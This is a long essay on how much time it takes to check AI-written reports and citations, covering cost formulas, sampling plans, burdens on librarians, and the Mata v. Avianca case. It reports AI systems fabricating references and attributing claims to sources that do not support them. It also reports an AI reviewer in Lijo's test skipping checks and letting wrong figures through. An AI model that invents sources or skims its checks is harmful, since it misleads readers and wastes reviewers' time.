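Fluent writing makes a wrong claim easier to accept. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised agreement from 78 to 83 per cent. Some explanations contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Such contradictions reduced agreement, but 70 per cent of people still agreed with the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that readers who lack time or knowledge judge an explanation by how smoothly it reads.

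People sometimes decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Those interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when they were confident in the AI. That can be sensible for a trivial task. But some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, and others had kept giving instructions without thinking about the content. A long exchange with an AI system is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked its output.

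Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people who monitor for occasional signals, such as faults, miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Errors were common in the material used in the experiments on checking: 30 per cent of the answers in Irons and colleagues' test, half in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues', and about four in ten of the claims that Huang and colleagues' specialists saw. A reader of a mostly sound report, with one bad claim in fifty, may well do worse than any of these groups.

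As a partial remedy, anyone running a long check can secretly mix in some sentences altered to contain errors and some confirmed to be correct, then score the two kinds separately. This measures the checkers' own sensitivity and false alarm rate, which Huang and colleagues' single score does not. It also gives the checkers more errors to find. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones.

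## How checking time grows with claims and sources

A careful check of a long report takes hours. The time depends on the number of sources, since the checker has to confirm and open each one, on the number of claim-source pairs to compare, and on the number of conclusions to weigh against the evidence:

checking time = sources × (minutes to confirm + minutes to open) + claim-source pairs × minutes to compare + conclusions × minutes to weigh

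Take a report with 40 sources, 78 pairs and 10 conclusions. Assume that a source takes 1 minute to confirm and 5 to open, a pair takes 3 minutes to compare, and a conclusion takes 10 minutes to weigh. These times are assumptions, not measurements. They give

40 × (1 + 5) + 78 × 3 + 10 × 10 = 574 minutes

or about 9.6 hours.

Doubling the number of claims also doubles the number of claim-source pairs and adds 3.9 hours. Doubling the number of sources adds 4 hours if the writer spreads the same number of citations over more papers. If the writer instead gives each claim twice as many citations, the number of pairs doubles too, and the total rises by 7.9 hours to 17.5 hours.

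Ten minutes per conclusion is probably too little. It leaves 15 seconds for each of the 40 sources, which is enough only if the checker remembers them or took notes. Returning to each source for one minute would take 40 minutes per conclusion, or 6.7 hours for all ten. This time is proportional to the number of conclusions times the number of sources, so doubling both would quadruple it.

Claims can also contradict one another, for example if a report puts the same fall in errors at 10 per cent on one page and 30 per cent on another. Comparing every pair of n claims takes n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of claims. 78 claims need 3,003 comparisons and 156 need 12,090. At ten seconds each, the time rises from 8.3 to 33.6 hours. A checker can avoid most of this by grouping claims by subject and comparing only within groups. Six groups of 13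 need 468 comparisons, or 1.3 hours, but the checker will miss any contradiction between claims in different groups.

### The size of real reports

Asta is a research assistant from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that writes short literature reviews. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked it ten questions about research evaluation and related subjects, then asked the same ten again four days later. The 20 reports ran from about 1,500 to 3,700 words, with 8 to 42 references and 35 to 113 citations in the text. The counts for the individual reports average 27 references and 74 citations. (For the first round, the paper gives an average of 22.2 references, but its own counts come to 26.2.)

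Under the assumed checking times, an average Asta report would take 6.4 hours to check, with a range of 2.7 to 9.9 hours, not counting any time for conclusions. Asta took between 1 minute 46 seconds and 4 minutes 12 seconds to write each report.

Someone who has checked one report and then asks for a new one may have to check most of the sources from scratch. When the same question was asked twice, the second report kept between 34 and 96 per cent of the first report's references, depending on the question.

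Newer models can increase both the number of checks and the time each one takes. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that in legal drafting, newer models cite more cases per document and draw on less familiar ones that can take longer to verify.

### Measured minutes

The assumed 3 minutes per comparison is close to a measured figure for simple claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three annotators each judged 1,913 claims from chatbot answers in Japanese, such as one about whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. The work took 294 person-hours, or about 3 minutes per annotator per claim. But software had already found up to ten web pages for each claim, so the annotators did not have to search.

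Specialist claims take much longer to check. Huang and colleagues had experts check 944 claims from deep research reports against the whole literature rather than one cited source. The four rounds of checking took more than 400 hours, or at least 25 minutes per claim. On the test claims, the first round took 65.5 per cent of the experts' time. If that share holds for all 944 claims, the first round took about 17 minutes per claim.

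The experts also got faster, taking just over half as long per claim in the second round as in the first, and about 30 per cent as long in the third and fourth. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the experts' growing familiarity with the reports and the evidence, although by then the experts also had a machine's argument to read. The minutes in the formula are therefore averages, since a checker's fifth claim from a source should take less time than the first.

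The most direct measurements of time per reference come from a project at Indiana University, where researchers logged their hours while writing reviews about bone with ChatGPT 4.0. *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review* (Margetts, Karnik and colleagues, 2024) covered Alzheimer's disease, *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article* (Awosanya, Harris and colleagues, 2024) covered COVID-19, and *Using AI to Write a Review Article* (Nazzal, Morris and colleagues, 2024) covered the role of nerves in healing fractures. For each subject, ChatGPT wrote one draft with references it chose itself and another with references people chose. The minutes per reference below come from dividing the logged fact-checking time by the number of references.

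| Review | ChatGPT's own references: faulty | Minutes each | People's references: faulty | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margetts and colleagues | 44% | 12 | 9% | 6 |
| Awosanya and colleagues | 71% | 15 | 20% | 7 |
| Nazzal and colleagues | 78% | 30 | 14% | 2.5 (per citation in the text) |

Checking went much faster when people had chosen the references, probably because they had already found and read the papers. They then don't need to confirm and open each source, so the work is mainly comparing claims with sources, and there are fewer faults to sort out.

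In the worked example, confirming, opening and comparing each source takes about 12 minutes, the low end of the 12 to 30 minutes measured for ChatGPT's own references. The 9.6-hour estimate could therefore be too low for a report with many faulty references. However, those measurements come from 2023 drafts, and a report from a current agent should have fewer faults. The checkers also differed in experience, and the quickest of the three AI-only checks was on a draft by a faculty member who knew the subject.

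The COVID-19 review took 219 hours with ChatGPT's help and 115 hours without it. Fact-checking accounted for only 11 of the extra 104 hours, and student and faculty edits accounted for 74. The least experienced author wrote the ChatGPT-assisted version, which may explain much of the difference. On the other two subjects, using ChatGPT reduced the total time.

### What software can take over

Software can confirm references quickly. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) reports that the tool of the same name takes at most 35 seconds per paper and about 12 minutes for 100 papers. A person then has to look up each reference it flags, so the manual checking time is the number of flags multiplied by the minutes per flag.

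Jaiswal and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Citation Accuracy*, give times for exposing a false reference at a simulated library desk. Following its DOI took 1 to 2 minutes, searching Scopus or Web of Science 3 to 5, and searching JSTOR or ProQuest 4 to 6. These times are plausible, but the evidence is thin because the study looked at 100 references and the journal accepted the paper two days after submission.

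At 5 minutes per flag, a tool with many false alarms can waste more time than it saves. In Badalova and Mayr's test, HalluCiteChecker flagged 28 per cent of the sound references. At that rate, a list of 40 sound references would produce about 11 flags, which would take 55 minutes to check. Confirming all 40 by hand takes 40 minutes at the assumed rate. Stringhini and Blackburn found a false alarm rate of 2.6 per cent for Hallucinator, which would produce about one flag for the same list.

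Software can also shorten the reading, but this helps only if the checker doesn't miss more errors. *FactReview* (2026) measured both time and errors found when students with reviewing experience assessed 36 research papers. Without help, they took 95.6 minutes per paper and found 5.6 of the known issues. With a report that linked each of the paper's claims to evidence, they took 24.8 minutes and found 9.4. With a report from OpenAI's Codex, they took 33.7 minutes and found 7.1. The times with help include reading the AI's report but not generating it. These were peer reviews, in which the evidence includes the results of running a paper's code, so the saving may be smaller for a literature review whose evidence is spread across 40 other papers.

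### The chance that a list is clean

Long reports also give errors more chances to occur. If each item is wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, then the chance that all n items are right is

chance of a clean list = (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a short answer with 8 items, to the 40 references in the worked example, and to its 78 claim-source pairs.

| Error rate per item | 8 items | 40 items | 78 items |
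|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 13% | 2% |
| 1% | 92% | 67% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 92% |

The error rate has to be below 0.9 per cent for there to be an even chance that all 78 pairs are right. The agents in the published tests fail far more often than that, so a reader can assume that a long report contains at least one unsupported claim, though how much that matters depends on the claim.

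Real errors are not independent. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, 49.34 per cent of the references in ChatGPT-5's orthopaedic answers were fully correct, and the median answer had 8 references. If errors were independent, the formula would give 0.4934^8, or 0.35 per cent, as the share of answers with every reference fully correct. The actual share was 8 per cent, more than twenty times as high.

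Part of the gap comes from list length, which varied from 3 to 18 references. A list of three has a 12 per cent chance of being error-free, so a few short lists raise the average a lot. But at most a quarter of the lists had fewer than 6 references, and at most half had fewer than 8. If errors were independent, less than 4 per cent of the lists would be error-free, even if all were as short as those limits allow. The remaining gap means that some answers were much more accurate than others.

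The subject of the question was probably one reason, since none of the answers about hip dysplasia in children, one of the study's four guidelines, had a fully correct list. Fabricated references were also concentrated in some answers. At least half of the answers had none, but one had seven, which would be very unlikely if each reference had the same independent 7 per cent chance of being fabricated.

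Clustering leaves the average at about four errors per answer here, but it lets a checker learn about the rest of a list from the first few references. Two false references at the top are a good reason to expect more, whereas the checker could infer nothing about the rest from them if errors were independent.

### When to stop checking

A checker who can't check everything has to decide how long to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats this problem as a search for a hidden error. Lijo argues that studies of the time AI saves should also count the errors that get through.

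In the model, a draft contains an error with probability q. The chance of finding it rises with the minutes spent checking, V, but each extra minute adds less than the one before:

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V ÷ κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Repairing it then costs R minutes. If the checker misses it, somebody loses c minutes dealing with it later. The checker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected trouble, and that point comes at

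best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. The threshold is then 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85 per cent.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
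|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

Checking time grows with the logarithm of the draft's error rate, so each tenfold fall in that rate saves 11.5 minutes, as long as the draft still has enough errors to need checking. The rate of errors that get through stays at 0.85 per cent, because a checker with a better draft stops sooner, when the remaining risk is the same as before. A better model therefore saves time at first, and improves the finished work only once its drafts are accurate enough to use unchecked.

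Making errors easier to find improves the finished work sooner. If finding an error took 2.5 minutes instead of 5, the share that gets through would fall to 0.42 per cent. This is a reason for reports to link each claim to a short passage.

Trusting a model too much does more harm than trusting it too little. In this example, a checker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but misses more errors, which brings the total loss to 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

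The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, which is false for many reports with citations. ChatGPT-5's orthopaedic answers, for example, averaged about four faulty references each. The model also fixes the checking time in advance, but a reasonable person who finds two false references will keep looking. The model therefore fits a single claim or figure better than a whole report. The logarithm depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that it fails with other curves. The result about trust holds for any curve, in that a checker who underestimates the error rate checks no more than one who knows it and lets through no fewer errors.

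Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. It checked short financial briefs with nine figures each. Its instructions gave the error rate and told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. On average, the reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but in 96 per cent of reviews it looked up either no figures or all nine. It switched from none to all at a rate between 2 and 5 per cent, close to the 4.5 per cent at which a full check is expected to save as much time as it takes. The average amount of checking fits the logarithm, but no single review behaved as the model predicts.

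The test supports the warning about trust more clearly. When 30 per cent of drafts contained an error but the instructions gave the rate as 3 per cent, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through. People might respond differently, since they rarely have an error rate or a price list to consult.

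### Hours logged on whole projects

If a person has to review everything, the review time limits how much time AI can save. Lijo calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where an expert needs 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Even if the model were instant and perfect, the expert could finish at most 3.7 times as fast.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini to write an 8,000-word assessment of whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. The assessment drew on 79 papers and went through 104 versions. The scientists logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work and estimated that a comparable assessment would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

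That estimate is the weak part of the comparison, because nobody wrote the same assessment without the assistant, and the scientists are among the paper's authors. The log counts time signed in to the tool, so it leaves out proofreading done elsewhere and can include up to 15 minutes of idle time at a stretch. It also doesn't separate checking from writing, so it can't provide the minutes needed in the formula for checking time.

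In the log, the number of references alone is a poor predictor of the time a section took. The section on whether the currents have slowed took 14 hours 48 minutes and cited 31 papers, or 29 minutes per paper. The section on impacts and risks took 45 minutes per paper. The conclusion cited 18 papers but took only 45 minutes, probably because the scientists had already read most of them for other sections. The evidence on the slowdown is disputed, which would also make it take longer to weigh.

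In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with chronic diseases. They changed only about 8 per cent of the content, and no draft had a safety-critical fault. Yet they reported no significant saving in time and effort, giving an average rating of 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant the same as writing the report themselves. They were responsible for every statement, so they had to read each draft in full, however accurate it was.

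This small study asked for opinions and did not time the work, and its three physicians disagreed. One rated the drafts clearly worse than manual work for saving time, and another rated them slightly better. Still, the result fits the formula for checking time, which depends on the number of claims, not the number of errors. A more accurate model shortens the work only if the checker can safely skip part of the check, or if fewer errors mean fewer long searches.

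### Time lost by librarians and readers

When a writer doesn't check a false reference, other people can spend much more time on it than the writer saved. Showing that a work doesn't exist usually takes longer than showing that it does, because a real work often turns up in the first search, while for a missing one the searcher has to go on to other databases. Trying the DOI, a citation index and a journal archive in turn takes 8 to 13 minutes, based on Jaiswal and Kumar's times. They say that a librarian's search that once took 5 minutes can now take 30 or more, but they give no measurements for that.

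Each reader who wants the cited work has to repeat the search. If ten people each spend 30 minutes on the same false reference, they lose 5 hours in total, whereas the writer could have checked it in a minute or two.

Much of this work goes to librarians. WCMU's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) reports that these requests are increasing. In *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, Ojala (2026) writes that "the requests keep coming", despite having expected fewer as more people learned that AI tools invent references. Some requests name journals that don't exist either. When a reader requests an article through an interlibrary loan, staff at two libraries may look for it.

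*When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?* analysed 19 comments that library workers posted on Reddit in April 2026. It concludes that AI is shifting their work towards checking and correcting plausible but wrong information. Because the comments are few and voluntary, the study can describe the problem but can't show how common it is. None of these accounts gives a total of hours lost, so the overall burden on libraries is unknown.

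Readers of published papers can face the same checking work. In March 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a librarian had searched for all 14 references in one article and found that 12 did not exist. The author said that she had submitted the wrong draft, and that AI tools had added false references as she revised it, some of which she had kept "to verify later". Showing that all 12 were false would take about two hours, at 8 to 13 minutes each.

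Some libraries may cut back on checking. In *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI*, Paul quotes the Library of Virginia's warning that it will probably have to tell users "we must limit how much time we spend verifying information".

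## Checking a sample or checking everything

A checker who doesn't have time to check a whole report can check a random sample of its claims. This works well for estimating the report's error rate, but not for removing every error, because any errors in the unchecked claims remain.

Suppose a library wants to know how often an agent's claims lack support. It checks 100 claim-source pairs, drawn at random from thousands, and 20 fail. The true rate is then probably between 13 and 29 per cent. The total number of pairs hardly affects this range. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), notes that population size has virtually no effect on the sample size an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. But the library has identified only 20 of what may be hundreds of unsupported claims.

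Factories use samples for another purpose, to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how to do this with as little inspection as possible. The US military used such methods on bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards institute NIST. Checking a reference doesn't destroy it, so the only reasons to sample references are to save time and money.

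*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) describes a sampling procedure for the Bell telephone system. An inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the number of defects in the sample is within a set limit. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece. Dodge and Romig warn that this procedure does not guarantee that every piece is sound.

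### The chance of finding a false reference

If a list has N references, k of them false, and the checker draws n at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only sound references. For 100 references with 2 fabricated, a sample of 10 misses both if both are among the 90 unchecked entries:

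1 − (90 × 89) ÷ (100 × 99) = 19 per cent

The table gives the chances for a list of 100, assuming that the checker recognises every false reference in the sample.

| False references | Sample of 10 finds one | Sample of 30 finds one | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample for a 95% chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 78 | 98 |
| 5 | 42% | 84% | 45 | 99 |
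| 10 | 67% | 98% | 25 | 100 |

Checking a small sample is a good way to catch a reference list with many false entries. But most published papers that contain false references have only one or two, and finding those requires checking nearly the whole list.

### When a sample is clean

Even if a sample of references contains no errors, the others may contain some. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n references is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after an error-free sample, which is about 3 ÷ n. For a sample of 30, the exact figure is 9.5 per cent.

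This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to proofreading, where finding no typos in 20 pages is still consistent with typos on up to 15 per cent of pages. The rule also fits the PCAOB's example, in which 60 items without a fault are enough if an auditor can tolerate a rate of 5 per cent.

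The limit is slightly lower for a short list because the checker has already cleared part of it. If the checker finds no false references among 30 out of 100, about 8 of the other 70 could still be false.

The rule ignores what the checker already knows about the system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using that knowledge, partly because a deliberately cautious limit can mislead when it is used in a later decision. Suppose earlier reports by the same system had 7 fabricated references among 100 checked. Adding the 30 clean ones gives 7 in 130, which lowers the estimate only from 7 per cent to 5.4. If the earlier reports had 1 in 300, the combined rate would be 0.3 per cent, far below the rule's limit. Pooling the results makes sense only if the reports cover similar subjects and come from similar versions of the system.

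A user can also apply the rule to work out how much evidence they need before trusting a system without checks. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 per cent confident of that, the user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

### Errors that come together

The formula for finding a false reference holds wherever the errors are in the list, if the checker draws the sample at random. The first ten entries are not a random sample. In the longer cardiology lists that Di Febo and colleagues requested from ChatGPT-5, all ten fabrications came after the eleventh entry, so a checker who stopped at the tenth would have found none.

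Clustering matters more when a checker wants to judge a system from several reports. Suppose a system writes ten reports with 100 references each, 20 of the 1,000 references are fabricated, and the checker has time to check 30 of them.

| Where the 20 fabrications are | 30 references from one report find one | 3 references from each report find one |
|---|---|---|
| Two in every report | 51% | 46% |
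| All in one report | 10% | 49% |

Spreading the checks across several reports helps a great deal if some reports have more errors than others, and it has little downside otherwise. If a checker finds no errors in 30 claims from one report, they may only have picked a good report.

Huang and colleagues therefore treated each report, rather than each claim, as an independent unit when they calculated the uncertainty in their results. With only 15 reports, DeepFact-Eval's lead of 14.7 percentage points over GPT-Researcher had a 95 per cent interval from 7.4 to 23.3.

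BSI's industrial standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that faults are independent. If one fault in an item is likely to cause others, the standard recommends classing the item as good or bad rather than counting its faults. By that rule, a reference with the wrong journal, volume and page numbers counts as one bad reference. Someone judging a system would likewise count a report with five fabrications as one bad report.

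### When one error should lead to a full check

Errors tend to cluster, so finding one makes others in the same list more likely. In the example where all 20 fabrications are in one report, a checker who finds one still has 19 to find.

The kind of error also affects how much to check. The PCAOB expects auditors to consider what caused a misstatement, and to consider the wider consequences if they discover fraud. A fabricated reference isn't necessarily fraud, but it suggests that nobody opened the source, and the same person or program probably handled the other references, so one fabrication is enough reason to look up all of them. A checker who finds a single small slip, such as a wrong page number that may have come from a database, can correct it and carry on with the sample.

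Such a rule saves time only if most reports are clean. In NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, the average amount of inspection is

average number checked = n + (chance that the sample fails) × (N − n)

A checker could check a sample of 30 references from a list of 100, then check the rest only if any of the 30 is fabricated. On average, this means checking 30 references if the list has no fabrications, 66 if it has 2 and 95 if it has 7. If a chatbot fabricates 7 per cent of its references, the checker might as well check the full list from the start.

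For the same reason, the smallest sample doesn't always lead to the fewest inspections. Dodge and Romig compare sampling plans for batches of 1,000 pieces. Under each plan, a batch with 3 per cent defects has only a 1 in 10 chance of passing. When 0.45 per cent of pieces are typically defective, a sample of 75 with no defects allowed requires 340 inspections per batch on average, because 29 per cent of batches fail and need a full check. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed requires an average of only 205.

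### Choosing what to check

A simple random sample is the easiest to carry out. The checker numbers the claims and has software pick at random which ones to check. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but the checker may spend most of the time on claims that nobody will use.

Harold Dodge wrote in 1942, in a passage that NIST quotes, that inspection should increase with the importance of what is being inspected and decrease as its known quality improves. Huang and colleagues chose claims for their specialists on much the same principle, which makes theirs a stratified sample, one that divides the items into groups and draws from each:

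1. Rate each claim's importance from 5 to 1. A 5 is a backbone claim, without which the main conclusion fails, and a 1 is irrelevant. Set a quota for each level, such as 40, 35, 20, 5 and 0 per cent. In a batch of 40, that gives 16, 14, 8, 2 and no claims.
2. Run an automatic checker on every claim, and give the claims it doubts a higher weight.
3. If a level has too few claims to fill its quota, share the spare places among the other levels.
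4. Draw claims at random within each level, with chances in proportion to their weights.

Suppose a level has 20 claims, and the automatic checker flags 5 as doubtful. If doubtful claims have a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 1, the weights add up to 30. Each doubtful claim has a 10 per cent chance of being the first one drawn, compared with 3.3 per cent for each of the others.

Checking a larger share of the central claims finds more of the errors that matter, but the sample's raw failure rate is then no longer a fair estimate for the whole report. Suppose a report has 20 central claims and 80 minor ones, and a checker who looks at 10 of each finds 1 bad central claim and 4 bad minor ones. The raw failure rate is 25 per cent, but weighting each group by its size gives 34 per cent. The PCAOB requires auditors to project each group's result separately and then add up the projections.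 If riskier claims are more likely to be selected, the estimate also has to correct for each claim's chance of selection. Huang and colleagues' test made no such correction, so its share of unsupported sentences is probably higher than the share in the full reports.

A sequential sample has no fixed size. Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* describes a version by the statistician Abraham Wald, which sets its limits from the two risks of a wrong decision. Suppose a checker would accept a list with 1 per cent false references but not one with 10 per cent. The checker allows a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the good list and a 10 per cent risk of accepting the bad one. The steps are:

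1. Put the references in random order and start with a score of 1.
2. After a sound reference, multiply the score by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. After a false one, multiply it by 0.10 ÷ 0.01, or 10.
3. Accept the list if the score falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. Reject it if the score reaches 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18.
4. Otherwise, check another reference.

With these numbers, 24 sound references in a row are enough to accept the list. One false reference raises the requirement to 48 sound ones, and a second false one among the first 19 leads to rejection. But the test assumes independent errors, and BSI recommends sequential plans for a single batch only if it is large and the expected error rate is well below 10 per cent. A single reference list fits these conditions poorly.

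A reviewer who will return a paper for any fabrication can use a simpler rule and check references in random order until one proves fabricated. With k fabrications among N references, the first is found on average at position (N + 1) ÷ (k + 1). That is about the 13th reference if 7 of 100 are fabricated, and the 34th if 2 are. The rule saves little work for an author, who has to find and repair every fabrication. It also gives a poor estimate of the error rate, because finding a fabrication early makes the list look worse than it is.

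Software can check every item once so that people can focus on the doubtful or important ones. arXiv works roughly like this. CERN Courier reports that an algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about those it misses.

How people should divide their checking time depends on the system that wrote the report. Tay finds that tools which retrieve real papers and check citations with ordinary code almost never invent references. Their remaining faults are small errors in the details and real papers cited for claims they don't support. His test covered only 100 references, so even a perfect result would be consistent with a fabrication rate of up to 3 per cent. Still, a person checking a report from such a tool should spend most of the time on whether the cited papers support the claims.

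### A plan for 100 references

Take a report with 100 references and 200 claim-source pairs, in which 2 references are fabricated. The times are the ones assumed earlier: 1 minute to confirm a source, 5 to open it, 3 to compare a pair and 5 to resolve a flag. A full check takes 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, before the checker weighs any conclusions. A mixed plan might look like this:

| Step | Items | Minutes |
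|---|---|---|
| Software looks up every reference, and a person resolves its flags | 100 references, about 5 flags | 25 |
| If a flag proves to be a fabrication, a person looks up the other references | 95 references | 95 |
| A person checks every pair behind the main conclusions | 20 pairs, 15 sources | 135 |
| A person checks a random sample of the other pairs | 30 pairs, 30 sources | 240 |

The total is 495 minutes, or a little over 8 hours. If the software catches 96 per cent of fabrications, as Hallucinator did on GPTZero's list, it has a 92 per cent chance of finding both fabricated references. A person who looked up 78 of the 100 references at random would find both 61 per cent of the time. The number of flags is based on an assumed false alarm rate of 2.6 per cent. With a much higher rate, looking up all 100 by hand would be quicker.

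The third step does not use sampling. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors to examine individually any item for which the risk of sampling isn't justified, and to sample only from the rest.

The checker should decide before the last step what result would lead to a full check. Two unsupported pairs among the 30 is a reasonable limit. A source that won't open should count toward that limit, much as the PCAOB treats missing documents as failures when an auditor tests a company's controls. If all 30 pairs pass, about 15 of the other 150 could still be unsupported.

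But a current agent's report will rarely pass. If a fifth of the pairs lack support, close to the rate Li and colleagues measured for OpenAI's agent, the sample will contain at least two failures 99 per cent of the time. The checker then has to spend the rest of the 20 hours, send the report back, or use only the claims that have passed. I think the last choice is best for most readers, who rarely need all 200.

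### Where one false reference is disqualifying

Some readers will reject a whole document for a single false reference. Fortune (2026) reports that, under long-standing academic norms, even one fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejecting a paper. An author submitting to a venue that applies this rule needs to know whether any false reference remains, which a low average rate cannot show. Checking a sample of 30 references would miss both fabrications in 49 per cent of lists that contain two.

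Dodge and Romig, the founders of sampling, wrote that characteristics of vital importance may not be suitable for sampling if inspecting every piece is feasible. That supports checking every reference, since confirming 100 takes less than two hours at the assumed rate, which is little compared with a rejected paper or a year's ban from arXiv. The case for checking whether every claim is supported is weaker, because that takes most of the 20 hours.

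The usual reply is that full checks miss errors too. In Quality Magazine, a writer with 42 years' experience of laboratories that calibrate measuring instruments calls 100 per cent review of their certificates "a myth" because reviewers make mistakes. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every transaction and still overlook a misstatement. Dodge and Romig's calculations assume that inspectors never miss a defect, but people reading a long report do miss errors. Even specialists missed at least a quarter of the planted errors in Huang and colleagues' study.

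But that is a poor argument for sampling, because people miss errors in samples too. If a checker catches only 60 per cent of unsupported claims and finds none in 30 pairs, the error rate could still be as high as about 16 per cent, rather than 10. Sampling finds more errors only if checking less makes people much more careful. Suppose 40 of the report's 200 pairs are unsupported. A tired checker who reads all 200 and catches 60 per cent of the errors finds 24. A fresh checker who reads a random half and catches 90 per cent of the errors in it finds 18 on average. The full check would find fewer only if the tired checker caught less than 45 per cent.

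Fatigue is a better reason to change how people do a full check than to check only a sample. They can start with the claims that matter most, so that any lapse in attention affects minor ones, and divide the work into short sessions. Running software as well helps if it catches errors that people miss. Suppose a person misses 20 per cent of fabrications and the software misses 4 per cent. If their misses were independent, together they would miss fewer than 1 in 100, but a fabricated reference that closely resembles a real one may well get past both.

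Sampling can also help find studies that the report left out. The PCAOB suggests that auditors look for sales a company never recorded by sampling its shipping documents instead of its sales ledger. For a literature review, the equivalent is to run a fresh search, sample the relevant studies it finds, and count how many of them the report cites.

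## False citations in court filings

Lawyers in American courts support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, which judges must follow or at least consider. A citation gives a case's name and where to find it. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which publishes federal appeals court decisions. An invented case is a fabricated reference, and a real case cited for something the court never decided is a misattributed claim. Unlike most journal articles, a court filing has an opponent with a good reason to look up its citations.

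### From filing to sanction

Mata v. Avianca made the problem famous in 2023. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), gives enough detail to follow one invented decision, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, from the first filing to the penalty.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because a treaty's two-year time limit had passed. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue the point, and it did so without citing any cases. When he asked for case law, specific holdings and then "more cases", it made up cases.

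A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023. He had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cited cases, named seven of them, and said the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The judge also searched and couldn't find several of the cases.

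On 11 April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the cited rulings. Two weeks later LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. The Varghese excerpt began with a claim over a man's death, then described a different man who had missed a flight because of overbooking. Its docket number belonged to another case. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided Varghese confirmed that the ruling was not genuine and that nobody of that name had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010.

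The judge then ordered LoDuca, and later Schwartz and the firm, to explain why he should not punish them. Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that the cases were false, and both men testified on 8 June. Schwartz said he had looked for the full Varghese decision without finding it, but had never imagined that ChatGPT could make up a case.

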